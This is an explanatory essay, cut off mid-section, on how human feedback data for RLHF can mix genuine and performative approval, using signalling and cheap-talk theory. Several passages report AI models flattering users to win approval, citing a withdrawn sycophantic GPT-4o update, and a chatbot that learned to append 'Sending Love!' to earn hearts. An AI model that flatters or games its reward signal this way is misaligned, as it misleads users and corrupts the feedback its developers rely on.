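# Separating genuine from performative endorsement in human feedback data

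## How approval becomes training data

Human feedback data are records of how people responded to an AI system's answers, such as which of two answers a paid worker preferred, which message a user marked with a thumbs-up, or how long someone kept talking. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records to train their models and to decide which version to release. The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce the kind of answers people preferred in these records. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert explains that developers rely on human feedback because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

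Training on human feedback treats expressed approval as genuine endorsement, which it often is. Endorsement is genuine when it reflects the person's own judgement of an answer and would survive more information, more time and real stakes. But people also express approval for other reasons, such as politeness, an audience, payment or a wish to influence the system. This is performative endorsement, and it looks the same in the data as genuine endorsement.

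### From a click to a changed model

A user who clicks the thumbs-up beneath a chatbot's answer can give the company the whole conversation as well as a rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on that conversation even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude, under which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID and may train on it.

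*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes how users' approval can become training data. It uses the "Love Reaction", a heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot leave by pressing and holding a message. A thumbs-up could be used the same way.

Approval is first recorded in a log. Each entry holds up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the answer, and a 1 if the answer received a heart or a 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, and a 0 doesn't distinguish users who hated the answer from those who liked it and moved on. Han and colleagues assembled a million entries and raised the share of hearts to 10% to have enough of them to learn from.

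They used these entries to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. They made it from a small language model by replacing the output layer with one that gives a single number, the probability of a heart. The reward model then scores answers that no user has ever read. One careless click hardly matters, but if careless clicks habitually lean in one direction, the reward model will carry that bias over to every conversation that resembles the rated ones.

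The last stage is updating the policy, the technical name for the model being trained, which here is the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot generated four answers, and the training program picked the highest-scoring one and adjusted the chatbot's parameters to make similar answers more likely. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 of these steps, each on a batch of 128. They also used two other reward models in the training, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In a test with real users, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version trained with no weight on them.

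User approval does not always train a model directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Meta's social chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so it based its main reward on comparisons by trained annotators. It used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select examples for fine-tuning. Users' clicks can also influence a release without being used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates among the figures the company checks when it tries out a new model on a small group of users.

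### Pairwise comparison and the Bradley–Terry model

A thumb rating or a heart applies to a single answer, but most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual sequence as fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model on comparisons, and then updating the policy.

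To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers and 70 choose A. The gap in scores that fits this result is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. Training approaches this gap gradually by reducing a penalty of $-\ln P$ for each recorded choice, where $P$ is the probability the formula gives to that choice. The average penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to its minimum, 0.61, at a gap of 0.85.

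Only the difference between two answers' scores is meaningful. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so scores of 0.85 and 0 are equivalent to scores of 10.85 and 10. Similarly, the chosen answer was only better than the one beside it, and both may have been wrong.

Now suppose that only 60 of the 100 raters weighed the content, and that they split evenly, 30 to 30. The other 40 chose A because it sounded friendlier. The count is again 70 to 30 and the gap is again 0.85, although the two answers tied on content. The standard method treats disagreement among raters as noise around one fixed preference. That does little harm when the noise is even. If the 40 had chosen at random, they would have shrunk any real gap without reversing it. But when the noise favours one answer, it gets counted as a difference in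 quality. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a typical dataset contains the prompt, the two answers, the choice and often a timestamp. Because the reason for the choice isn't recorded, the two cases look the same in the data.

The policy update then pushes against these scores. In Lambert's notation it maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

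The first term is the average score of the model's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for differing from the model at the start of training, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The penalty limits how far training can change the model to raise its score, but it doesn't correct wrong scores.

### What each kind of feedback costs the person

Comparisons and thumbs are two of several sorts of evidence, and they ask very different things of the people who supply them.

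| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Paid comparisons | Reads two answers and picks one | Working time, for which the developer pays |
| User ratings | Clicks a thumb or an emoji | About a second, and some privacy |
| Engagement | Sends messages, stays, comes back | Time, spent for the person's own purposes |
| Stated preferences | Answers a survey or writes a comment | A few minutes; nothing hangs on the answer |
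| Later behaviour | Rephrases, complains, keeps or discards the work | Effort, and the consequences of relying on the answer |

Developers pay a lot for human comparisons. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000, delivered over some six weeks. Frontier companies still buy them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers who help to improve the models through "preference selection". These workers are paid for their time, and unless somebody checks, they earn as much for a hasty choice as for a careful one.

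Rating a response takes almost no effort, yet only 1–3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to a figure cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 people about their use of ChatGPT's feedback features and concluded that the design favours quick, frequent remarks on the model's performance and discourages discussion among users. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, a benchmark built from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, argue that explicit ratings are rare but reliable because people gain next to nothing by giving them. This is only half right, because people with nothing to gain have little reason to lie but also no reason to think hard about their rating. Users give up some privacy when they click, but this doesn't help distinguish sincere ratings from idle ones,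 since both give up the same amount.

Still, low-effort clicks carry some information. Han and colleagues found that when the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people may return to a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with good answers, but purely random clicking would not have produced them.

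Users' later behaviour provides far more data than explicit feedback. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 reworded ones. Later behaviour also shows dissatisfaction more often than satisfaction. *DRIFT* (2025) reports signs of dissatisfaction in 12% of one collection of real conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5%. But this behaviour can be hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues observe that a user may share an answer to praise it or to mock it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers two reasons besides a poor answer for an unhappy follow-up: a badly written prompt and a refusal. A user may be unhappy with a refusal even if it was correct.

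### Four ways approval can mislead

Sometimes a person has no preference between two answers, but the log still records a choice, because a rater's job is to choose and some comparison scales don't allow ties. Lambert shows a pair of answers that ChatGPT once asked him to compare, which were so similar in content that any preference between them would be hard to believe.

People sometimes express approval to be polite or to play to an audience. Han and colleagues report that Meta AI users often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly. Such a heart is more a goodbye than an assessment of the last message, but it is counted as approval of that message.

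The person may also want to influence the model or a ranking. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". The motive is plainer in public rankings. On the site Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, reports that the company behind it reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026 by selling evaluations, which gives some idea of how much a high ranking may be worth. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, under one method for combining several raters' preferences, a single rater who reports strategically can in the worst case reduce the value of the resulting model to almost nothing, however much data the developer collects. Honest raters therefore do not always outweigh a dishonest one, though the proof does not establish how often raters try this or how likely the worst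 case is.

Finally, the model may have induced the approval by flattering, misleading or pressuring the person. This induced approval is sincere, unlike the approval in the other cases. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, which probably contributed to the excessive flattery of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Lambert notes that some researchers have considered having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, so that the judge is not the person the model is agreeing with.

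Endorsement is genuine if the approval would last. This is a matter of degree, and it can be tested by giving the person more information, asking again in a month, or attaching a consequence to the answer. A sceptic might object that people have no judgement of their own for a rating to reflect or misrepresent. Lambert notes that preferences shift during labelling and depend on how a question is framed, and he cites the economist Amartya Sen for the older point that a choice is not the same thing as a preference. The objection would be fatal if genuine endorsement meant a fixed quantity inside the head, but lasting approval does not require one.

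### Two signalling games

Economists and biologists use the word signal for an observable act from which a receiver infers something hidden about the sender. In human feedback, a rating is a signal from which the developer infers the rater's opinion of an answer. A free click comes close to what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that cheap talk can still inform when both sides want much the same thing. A user who hopes for better answers wants much the same thing as the developer.

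In the other exchange, the model is the sender and the rater is the receiver. The quality of the answer is hidden, and the signal is how the answer looks: its length, layout, confidence and warmth. The model need not intend to send this signal, because training strengthens whatever features win approval, whether or not the answer is good. When Han and colleagues put too much weight on hearts, their chatbot began signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!". Nie and colleagues guard against milder versions of this problem by discarding pairs of answers that differ too much in length or number of emoji, and by watching for stock phrases that appear more often in the winning answers.

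Suppose a developer charged fifty cents for every thumbs-up. Most people with no opinion would stop clicking, and so would most people who click out of politeness. But a company protecting its ranking might gladly pay, and so might a user whom the model has flattered into believing the answer is excellent. The fee changes which approvals reach the developer, but it may not change how the model influences raters, because paying fifty cents tells them nothing new about the answer. Spending an hour running a chatbot's code also takes something from the user, but it can inform their rating because it helps them find out whether the code works.

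## When a signal can be believed: Spence's model and cheap talk

Charging for a thumbs-up would put off some insincere clickers, but it might put off sincere ones too. A cost makes the signal credible only if people with a genuine opinion are willing to bear it and imitators are not. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this happens, using the example of job applicants who get an education to impress employers.

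### Education as a signal

Spence imagines an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Both can acquire an amount $y$ of education, which costs a low-productivity worker $y$ and a high-productivity worker $y/2$, counting money, time and mental strain. In the example, education does not raise productivity.

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least $y^*$ of education produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and sets wages to match. Stopping short of $y^*$ earns a worker nothing, and neither does going beyond it, so each worker chooses between no education and exactly $y^*$. A low-productivity worker gets 1 without education and $2 - y^*$ with it, and so stays out if $y^*$ is above 1. A high-productivity worker gets 1 without education and $2 - y^*/2$ with it, and so signs up if $y^*$ is below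 2. Any threshold that meets both conditions will sort the workers:

$$1 < y^* < 2$$

At a threshold of 1.5, for example, a low-productivity worker would end up with 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so they don't study. A high-productivity worker ends up with 1.25 by studying, which is also better than 1, so they do. The employer then finds that educated workers produce 2 and uneducated ones 1, and has no reason to change the wages. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently and nobody would gain by acting otherwise.

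Raising the education threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each high-productivity worker another 0.4 but gives the employer no new information. Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are equally large and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, low-productivity workers get 1, and high-productivity workers always end up below 1.5 after paying for their education.

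The same costs can also produce a pooling equilibrium, in which everyone acts alike. Suppose the groups are equally large and the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1.5, the average productivity, to anyone without education. A high-productivity worker would net only 1.25 by studying, so nobody studies. The employer never meets an educated applicant and never learns whether its belief about them was right.

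A signal may also take effort to send and still be uninformative, because everyone sends it. Suppose the employer pays 1 to anyone with less than 0.4 units of education and 1.5 to anyone with more. Both groups now find it worth studying, so the employer still can't tell them apart. Ratings could become uninformative in the same way. If users came to think it rude to end a conversation without giving a heart, nearly everyone would give one, and a developer would learn little from the hearts, however much effort they took to give.

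### The single-crossing condition

A signal can separate honest people from imitators only if sending it is relatively easier, or more rewarding, for the honest ones. Economists call this the single-crossing condition. In Spence's example, a low-productivity worker needs a raise of 1 to make up for another unit of education, while a high-productivity worker needs only 0.5. On a graph of wages against education, a line through the combinations a worker likes equally well is therefore twice as steep for the low-productivity worker. The two workers' lines cross only once, which gives the condition its name.

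If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice. More generally, if a unit of education costs low-productivity workers $a_1$ and high-productivity workers $a_2$, the threshold has to lie between $1/a_1$ and $1/a_2$. This range shrinks to nothing as the costs become equal.

A signal can separate two groups only if its cost differs between them, but Spence shows that this difference isn't sufficient. Suppose people can acquire education only in lumps of one unit or three. Three units would cost a high-productivity worker 1.5, which is more than the raise of 1. One unit would cost a low-productivity worker exactly as much as the raise, so it would not deter them. An amount of the right size would separate the groups, but people can't acquire it. This matters for rating buttons, which usually take one fixed amount of effort.

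In *Job Market Signaling*, the signal costs some types more than others. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) contrasts this with a case in which the cost is the same for everyone but the benefits differ. An observer who sees someone send the signal can then infer that the person expected to gain more than it cost.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo mainly examine what happens when AI reduces the mental effort a task takes. In the education example, if AI halves the effort of studying for everyone, the threshold must move up to between 2 and 4, but it still sorts people because studying remains harder for the low-productivity workers. If AI lets those workers study as easily as the others, no threshold works. They cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher, who found that people judged an apology less sincere when its writer had relied heavily on AI, but did not mind help with spelling.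 Written feedback has a similar problem. A thoughtful paragraph about an answer was once decent evidence that the rater had read the answer, but a chatbot can now write that paragraph for a rater who hasn't.

### Putting a price on a button

Suppose that pressing a rating button costs $c$, in whatever unit we use to measure trouble. A genuine endorser gains $g$ from being heard, perhaps because they hope for more answers like this one. A performer gains $p$ from pressing it for some other reason, such as politeness. Each of them presses if the gain is larger than the cost, so the button separates them only if

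$$p < c < g$$

Suppose a genuine endorser gains 3 from pressing the button and a polite performer gains 1. If pressing is free, both press. If it costs 2, the genuine endorser still comes out ahead by 1, but the performer would lose 1 and so doesn't press. Now suppose the performer is instead a vendor who wants its model to rank higher, or an organised group of fans, and gains 5 from pressing. This performer would come out ahead by 3 and would still press.

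| Cost of pressing | Genuine endorser (gains 3) | Polite performer (gains 1) | Vendor or fan group (gains 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Presses | Presses | Presses |
| 2 | Presses | Doesn't press | Presses |
| 4 | Doesn't press | Doesn't press | Presses |
| 6 | Doesn't press | Doesn't press | Doesn't press |

Any cost high enough to stop the vendor also stops the genuine endorser. At a cost of 4, the button is worse than a free one because only the people the developer wanted to keep out still press it. The developer may not notice, because if presses fall by half after the cost rises, the developer can't tell from the count alone who stopped pressing.

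A price also doesn't help with induced approval, because a flattered user gains 3 from pressing, just as a genuine endorser does, and will press whenever the endorser does. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability but not to another. Similarly, a cost can separate sincere users from merely polite ones without separating well-informed users from misled ones.

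To keep out a vendor who gains 5, the developer needs a requirement that costs the vendor more than 5 and the genuine endorser less than 3. Suppose the button works only after the user has run the code in the answer. A programmer who needed the code would have run it anyway, so the requirement adds almost no work for them, while a vendor with a thousand accounts would have to run it a thousand times. If the vendor can easily automate this, the difference disappears. The same comparison between the costs to an honest sender and a cheat arises in Zahavi's handicap principle, the best-known account of costly signals in biology. A developer could also change the gains by paying raters in a way that rewards honest reports.

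Spence gives an example from lending of a characteristic that people could fake but don't. An applicant could buy a house just to look creditworthy, but it would cost far more than the benefit of the loan. House ownership therefore remains informative because faking it costs so much relative to the gain. If a ranking is worth millions to a vendor, a good deal of fakery would be worth paying for.

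Even a well-chosen price stops people whose approval is genuine but mild from pressing the button. Suppose 100 people see answer A, all of them find it decent, and each would gain 1.5 from having that approval heard. Another 100 people see answer B. It delights 20 of them, who would each gain 3, and the other 80 are indifferent. With a free button and no performers, A gets 100 presses and B gets 20. At a price of 2, A gets none and B still gets 20.

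The price has reversed the ranking even though neither set of data contains a false approval. The example assumes that people who like an answer more also care more about being heard. That won't always be true, but some link seems likely. If so, a developer who charges for approval is measuring how strongly people feel as well as how many approve. A model trained on the result would learn to delight a few users instead of being useful to most.

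### What free messages can convey

A message that takes no effort to send, such as a click on a feedback button, can still be credible if the sender has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes on game theory, gives the example of villagers who must each decide whether to go hunting. The hunt succeeds only if everyone joins, and each villager privately knows how much effort it would take them. Without communication, nobody goes. If they first call out "yes" or "no", everyone for whom a successful hunt would be worth the effort says yes, and they hunt if everyone says yes. Someone who wouldn't go anyway gains nothing by saying yes, so the others can believe a yes.

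The more interesting case is a sender whose interests are close to the receiver's but not identical. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that such a sender will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof and corrected them, but the theorem itself was right.)

Suppose a rater's opinion of an answer is a number $t$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer sees the rating and decides how strongly to train the model towards the answer, on the same scale. The developer wants the training strength to equal $t$, but the rater wants it to equal $t + b$, where $b$ is the rater's bias, perhaps because they are fond of this model or think the company undervalues answers of this kind. Each has a loss proportional to the square of the gap between the strength chosen and the strength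 they want.

The rater can't credibly report the exact value of $t$. If the developer took every report at face value, a rater with an opinion of 0.60 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.65. The developer would learn to subtract 0.05, the rater would add more to compensate, and exact numbers would lose their meaning. A coarse message stays informative because exaggerating it means moving to the next category, which may overshoot what the rater wants.

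The arithmetic shows how coarse the messages have to be. Suppose they divide the scale into $N$ intervals. On hearing a message, the developer's best guess is the middle of its interval. A rater whose opinion lies exactly on a border must be equally happy with the message on either side, or people near the border would switch. The rater's ideal point, which is $b$ above the border, must therefore lie halfway between the two middles, and this works only if the upper interval is longer than the lower one by $4b$. If the shortest interval has length $\ell$, the lengths are $\ell$, $\ell + 4b$, $\ell + 8b$ and so on, and they must add up to 1:

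$$N\ell + 2bN(N-1) = 1$$

Since $\ell$ has to be positive, $N$ messages can survive only if

$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages are possible. They cover opinions from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. With a bias of 0.25, the left side is exactly 1 for two messages, so only one message is possible. It carries no information because everyone sends it.

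A thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating has two values, so it can convey information only if the bias is below 0.25. The same formula gives the opinion at which the rater switches from one button to the other, which lets us calculate what share of the developer's uncertainty about the rater's opinion, measured as variance, a single rating removes.

| Rater's bias $b$ | Opinions behind a thumbs-down | Opinions behind a thumbs-up | Uncertainty removed |
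|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | No border exists | No border exists | 0% |

When the bias is small, a choice between thumbs-up and thumbs-down works surprisingly well. At a bias of 0.05, it removes 72% of the uncertainty, not much less than the 81% that three messages would remove. As the bias grows, a thumbs-up becomes vaguer and a thumbs-down more precise. At 0.2, only the most dissatisfied tenth of raters give a thumbs-down, so it shows that they really did dislike the answer, while a thumbs-up could come from anyone else. A developer who suspects that users lean towards approval should therefore pay more attention to the rare thumbs-downs.

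Finer scales don't solve the problem. A five-star scale can convey five distinct meanings only if the bias is below 0.025, and a ten-point scale can convey ten only if the bias is below about 0.006. Raters with larger biases might still use all five ratings, but the developer could not rely on the difference between four and five stars.

These figures are upper limits. Dean notes that a "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which senders choose messages at random and receivers ignore them. Messages get their meaning only from convention, and Dean says the names of football teams would work equally well. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, by Kartik, gives some reason to expect the more informative outcome. In its model, the sender can visibly waste money as well as send a free message. As the amount available to waste shrinks to zero, only the most informative equilibrium of ordinary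 cheap talk remains among those Kartik singles out.

The theory also leaves out two kinds of rater who matter in practice. Everyone in Crawford and Sobel's model has an opinion, so the table doesn't apply to somebody who clicks without one. Everyone in the model also wants the developer's response to rise with the quality of the answer, but a vendor may want high ratings for its model regardless of quality. The developer could discard vendors' ratings if it knew which they were, but it usually doesn't, and it faces raters who differ both in their opinions and in how far they will go to influence the outcome.

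### Why higher stakes make ratings less informative

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study signals from senders who differ in two hidden traits. A sender's natural action is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it. Their gaming ability is how easily they can push the action higher. Frankel and Kartik find that as the incentive to look good grows, observers learn less about the natural action and more about the gaming ability.

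They use a simple version in a follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019). Write $\eta$ for the natural level of a score, $\gamma$ for gaming ability, $w$ for the weight that the decision-maker gives to the score, and $m$ for how easy the score is to manipulate in general. A sender who raises the score to $x$ gains $wx$ and pays $(x - \eta)^2 / (2m\gamma)$. The first bit of gaming is almost free and each further bit costs more, so the sender stops at

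$$x = \eta + m w \gamma$$

Suppose two chatbots compete in a public ranking, and let $m$ be 1. The better one would naturally score 7, and its company does nothing to influence votes. The other would naturally score 5, but its company has a gaming ability of 4. If little depends on the ranking and $w$ is 0.25, the better chatbot wins 7 to 6. If a lot depends on it and $w$ is 1, the better chatbot loses 9 to 7.

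If both companies had the same gaming ability, both scores would rise equally and a reader of the ranking could subtract the increase. Gaming makes the ranking less informative when companies differ in their ability to do it. In slides for the same follow-up, Frankel and Kartik (2020) explain that the single-crossing condition fails here because one visible number reflects two hidden traits. In Spence's example, the people who find education easier are the ones the employer wants, but a high score in a ranking may come from either a good model or determined marketing.

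How quickly the visible score loses information as the weight $w$ rises depends on how much people vary. If natural scores and gaming abilities vary equally and independently, and $m$ is still 1, the visible score accounts for a share $1/(1 + w^2)$ of the variation in natural scores. That share is 100% when nothing depends on the score ($w = 0$), 80% at a weight of 0.5, 50% at 1, and 20% at 2.

Frankel and Kartik's first paper adds that letting more observers see people's actions can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. This matters for any rating with several uses. If a company reads votes on its chatbot only to find bugs, outsiders have little reason to manipulate them. Once customers and investors read the same votes, manipulating them becomes worthwhile, and the company's engineers learn less from them.

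A decision-maker can respond by giving the data less weight, and Frankel and Kartik work out how much less in the follow-up. Suppose a developer finds that ratings matched quality perfectly when nothing depended on them, and so gives them a weight of 1. People start gaming the ratings, so the developer measures again and lowers the weight. This repeats until the weight fits the behaviour it produces, at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik show that the developer can do better still by lowering the weight further, to about 0.59.

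In their example, the naive weight gives an average squared error of 1, even when the developer corrects for the average amount of gaming. That is no better than ignoring the ratings. The error falls to about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and to 0.29 at 0.59, so most of the improvement comes from noticing the gaming.

The last step is also hard to keep up. At a weight of 0.59, people game the ratings less, so the ratings become more reliable and the developer will be tempted to raise the weight to 0.74, which would bring the gaming back. Competition increases the temptation, because a company that holds back makes less use of its data than its rivals do.

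The result depends on the decision-maker not valuing gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a college that reads test scores. Skill at preparing for a test may also help a student later, and if the college values that skill enough, it should give the scores more weight instead of less. It's hard to think of a similar benefit when a vendor organises votes for its own model.

There is some evidence that allowing for manipulation works in practice. CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction*, a project page from a Columbia University research centre, describes a field experiment in Nairobi with a custom-built app. Rules designed to anticipate that people would change their behaviour made better decisions in use than ordinary machine-learning rules. The researchers also estimated that telling people how the rules worked would reduce accuracy only slightly in this setting.

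## Zahavi's handicap principle and the cost of cheating

In Spence's model, education is a credible signal because it costs low-productivity workers too much. Zahavi's handicap principle, the best-known theory of signals in biology, makes the simpler claim that signals are credible because they burden the signaler. If that were true, a developer could make feedback more trustworthy just by making it harder to give.

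### Signals as handicaps

Peahens prefer peacocks with long, colourful trains, which look burdensome and likely to attract predators. Darwin argued that such ornaments evolve because the extra matings outweigh the harm to survival, but he didn't explain why females prefer them. In *Mate Selection*, the biologist Amotz Zahavi (1975) suggested that females prefer them because they are a burden. A handicap tests a male's quality, so a peahen who picks a male that has survived with a huge train gets a healthy mate.

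As Penn and Számadó recount in *The Handicap Principle* (2019), Zahavi later argued that honest signals have to be wasteful as well as costly, and that this holds for all signalling in nature. Critics objected that natural selection favours efficient traits over wasteful ones. Zahavi replied that signals evolve by a separate process that favours waste, but Számadó, Zachar and Penn point out in *A general signalling theory* (2025) that he never explained how this process works.

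The argument also had a gap. A male who wastes resources proves he is strong only if a weak male couldn't sustain the same waste. In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen published a model that seemed to fill this gap by assuming that display reduces a weak male's chances of survival more than a strong male's.

Suppose a longer tail brings a surviving male 40% more offspring, but growing it multiplies a strong male's chance of survival by 0.9 and a weak male's by 0.5. A strong male with a longer tail can expect 26% more offspring (1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26), and a weak male 30% fewer (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.70). Only strong males gain from a long tail, so females can trust it as a sign of strength.

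Most biologists took Grafen's model as proof that Zahavi had been right. Grafen agreed, writing that a character which signals quality "must be a handicap", a line quoted in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. The handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

But the example doesn't support the claim that handicapping the signaller makes a signal honest. Suppose the tail multiplied every male's chance of survival by 0.8. It would now reduce strong males' survival by twice as much as before, yet both kinds of male would gain 12% by growing it, and females would learn nothing from it. The strong male in the first example also isn't wasting anything, since his tail increases his number of offspring overall.

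### Honest signals that cost nothing

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread the model. Honest signals in it are costly, but it doesn't follow that the cost makes them honest. They think the model instead supports a suggestion Zahavi made in 1977, that males adjust their display to what their condition can bear. A male who does this is investing efficiently, which is close to the opposite of proving himself by waste.

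A signal can be honest without costing the sender anything, even when sender and receiver want different things. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) shows this with cost-free versions of two standard models, Grafen's and one of chicks begging their parents for food. A penalty for lying is enough to keep senders honest, and honest senders never incur it. This helps explain how human language can work, since speaking takes almost no effort but a liar may lose friends or face punishment.

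The penalty can also be the loss of future cooperation. According to *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, low-cost signals can evolve between individuals with opposed interests if they deal with each other repeatedly.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) generalised the result in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They found that in a broad class of signalling games, an honest sender's cost at equilibrium can take any value, including a negative one. Honesty is stable if exaggerating would leave the sender worse off, whatever that cost is.

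Suppose a male bird gains 3 if females take his long call as a sign of strength. The table shows which males would make the call at different costs, assuming females believed it.

| Cost to a strong bird | Cost to a weak bird | Who would call | What the call tells females |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Both | Nothing |
| 2 | 5 | Strong birds only | The bird is strong |
| 0 | 5 | Strong birds only | The bird is strong |
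| −1 | 5 | Strong birds only | The bird is strong |

Apart from any mating benefit, a weak bird might lose 5 by calling because the call attracts predators it can't outfly. A strong bird might gain 1 if predators are no threat to it and the call also keeps rivals away from its food. It would then call even if no female were listening. The call is just as informative when strong birds gain 1 as when they lose 2, as long as weak birds would still lose overall by making it.

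Számadó is an author of all four of these critical works, so they are not independent of one another. A single counterexample is enough to show mathematically that honest signals needn't be costly, whoever provides it. The claim about real animals is harder to settle. Számadó, Zachar and Penn say that decades of research have produced no unambiguous evidence for the handicap principle, and they list studies of peacocks' trains, deer antlers and chicks' begging calls that failed to find what it predicts.

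A weaker form of Zahavi's view is defensible. Some biologists kept the word "handicap" but redefined it as a signal that burdens low-quality senders more, and Grafen's model supports the view in that sense. Honest senders often bear a burden too, since they can't avoid it when the only way to deter cheats is to impose it on everyone, as with education in Spence's example. But they bear it because nobody has found a less burdensome way to deter cheats, and a better-designed signal could spare them.

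### Partly honest signals

Signals can also be informative when cheating sometimes benefits the cheat. In 2013 Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger described a "hybrid" equilibrium in which the signal handicaps cheats too little to deter them all, but some still don't send it because receivers don't always respond to it.

Suppose a quarter of males are strong. A female gains 1 by mating with a strong male and loses 1 by mating with a weak one, while any male gains 1 from mating. A call costs strong males 0.1 and weak males 0.2. The call would have to cost weak males 1 to deter all of them. At 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which all strong males and a third of weak males call, and females accept a fifth of the callers. A weak male who calls has a one-in-five chance of gaining 1, which just covers his cost, so he does equally well by calling or staying silent.

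In the example, all 25 strong males and 25 of the 75 weak ones call. The call therefore raises the chance that a male is strong from 25% to 50%, and a silent male is always weak. The calls are informative even though females only break even on the callers they accept and would do equally well by ignoring the calls.

Partly honest signalling may be more common than fully honest signalling. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated a standard biological model in which both were possible. Handicap signalling, the fully honest kind, rarely evolved, while the partly honest hybrid evolved far more often. A developer should probably expect ratings to be similarly mixed, with some false approvals among the honest ones.

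### What a false approval costs

To judge whether a sign of approval is credible, a developer should therefore compare what a person would lose by faking it with what they would gain. The effort honest people put into showing approval is a poor guide to its credibility.

Suppose a developer required a 200-word explanation with every thumbs-up. An honest user might spend ten minutes writing one, while someone with a chatbot could fake one in ten seconds, so the burden would fall mainly on the people the developer wants to hear from. Requiring users to run an answer's code before they rate it works better, because programmers who needed the code have already run it.

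The cost of faking a signal can be hard to see because few people fake a signal that works well. Lachmann and colleagues recommend that biologists test signalling theory by measuring the cost of deviating from honest behaviour instead of the cost that honest animals incur. A developer could do the same by hiring people to fake approval and recording how much time and money it took them.

Like a price on the button, a penalty for false approval doesn't deter users whom the model has flattered, because they aren't lying.

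### When AI made applications cheap

Job applications show what happens when a signal suddenly becomes easy to fake. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the freelancer's profile. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

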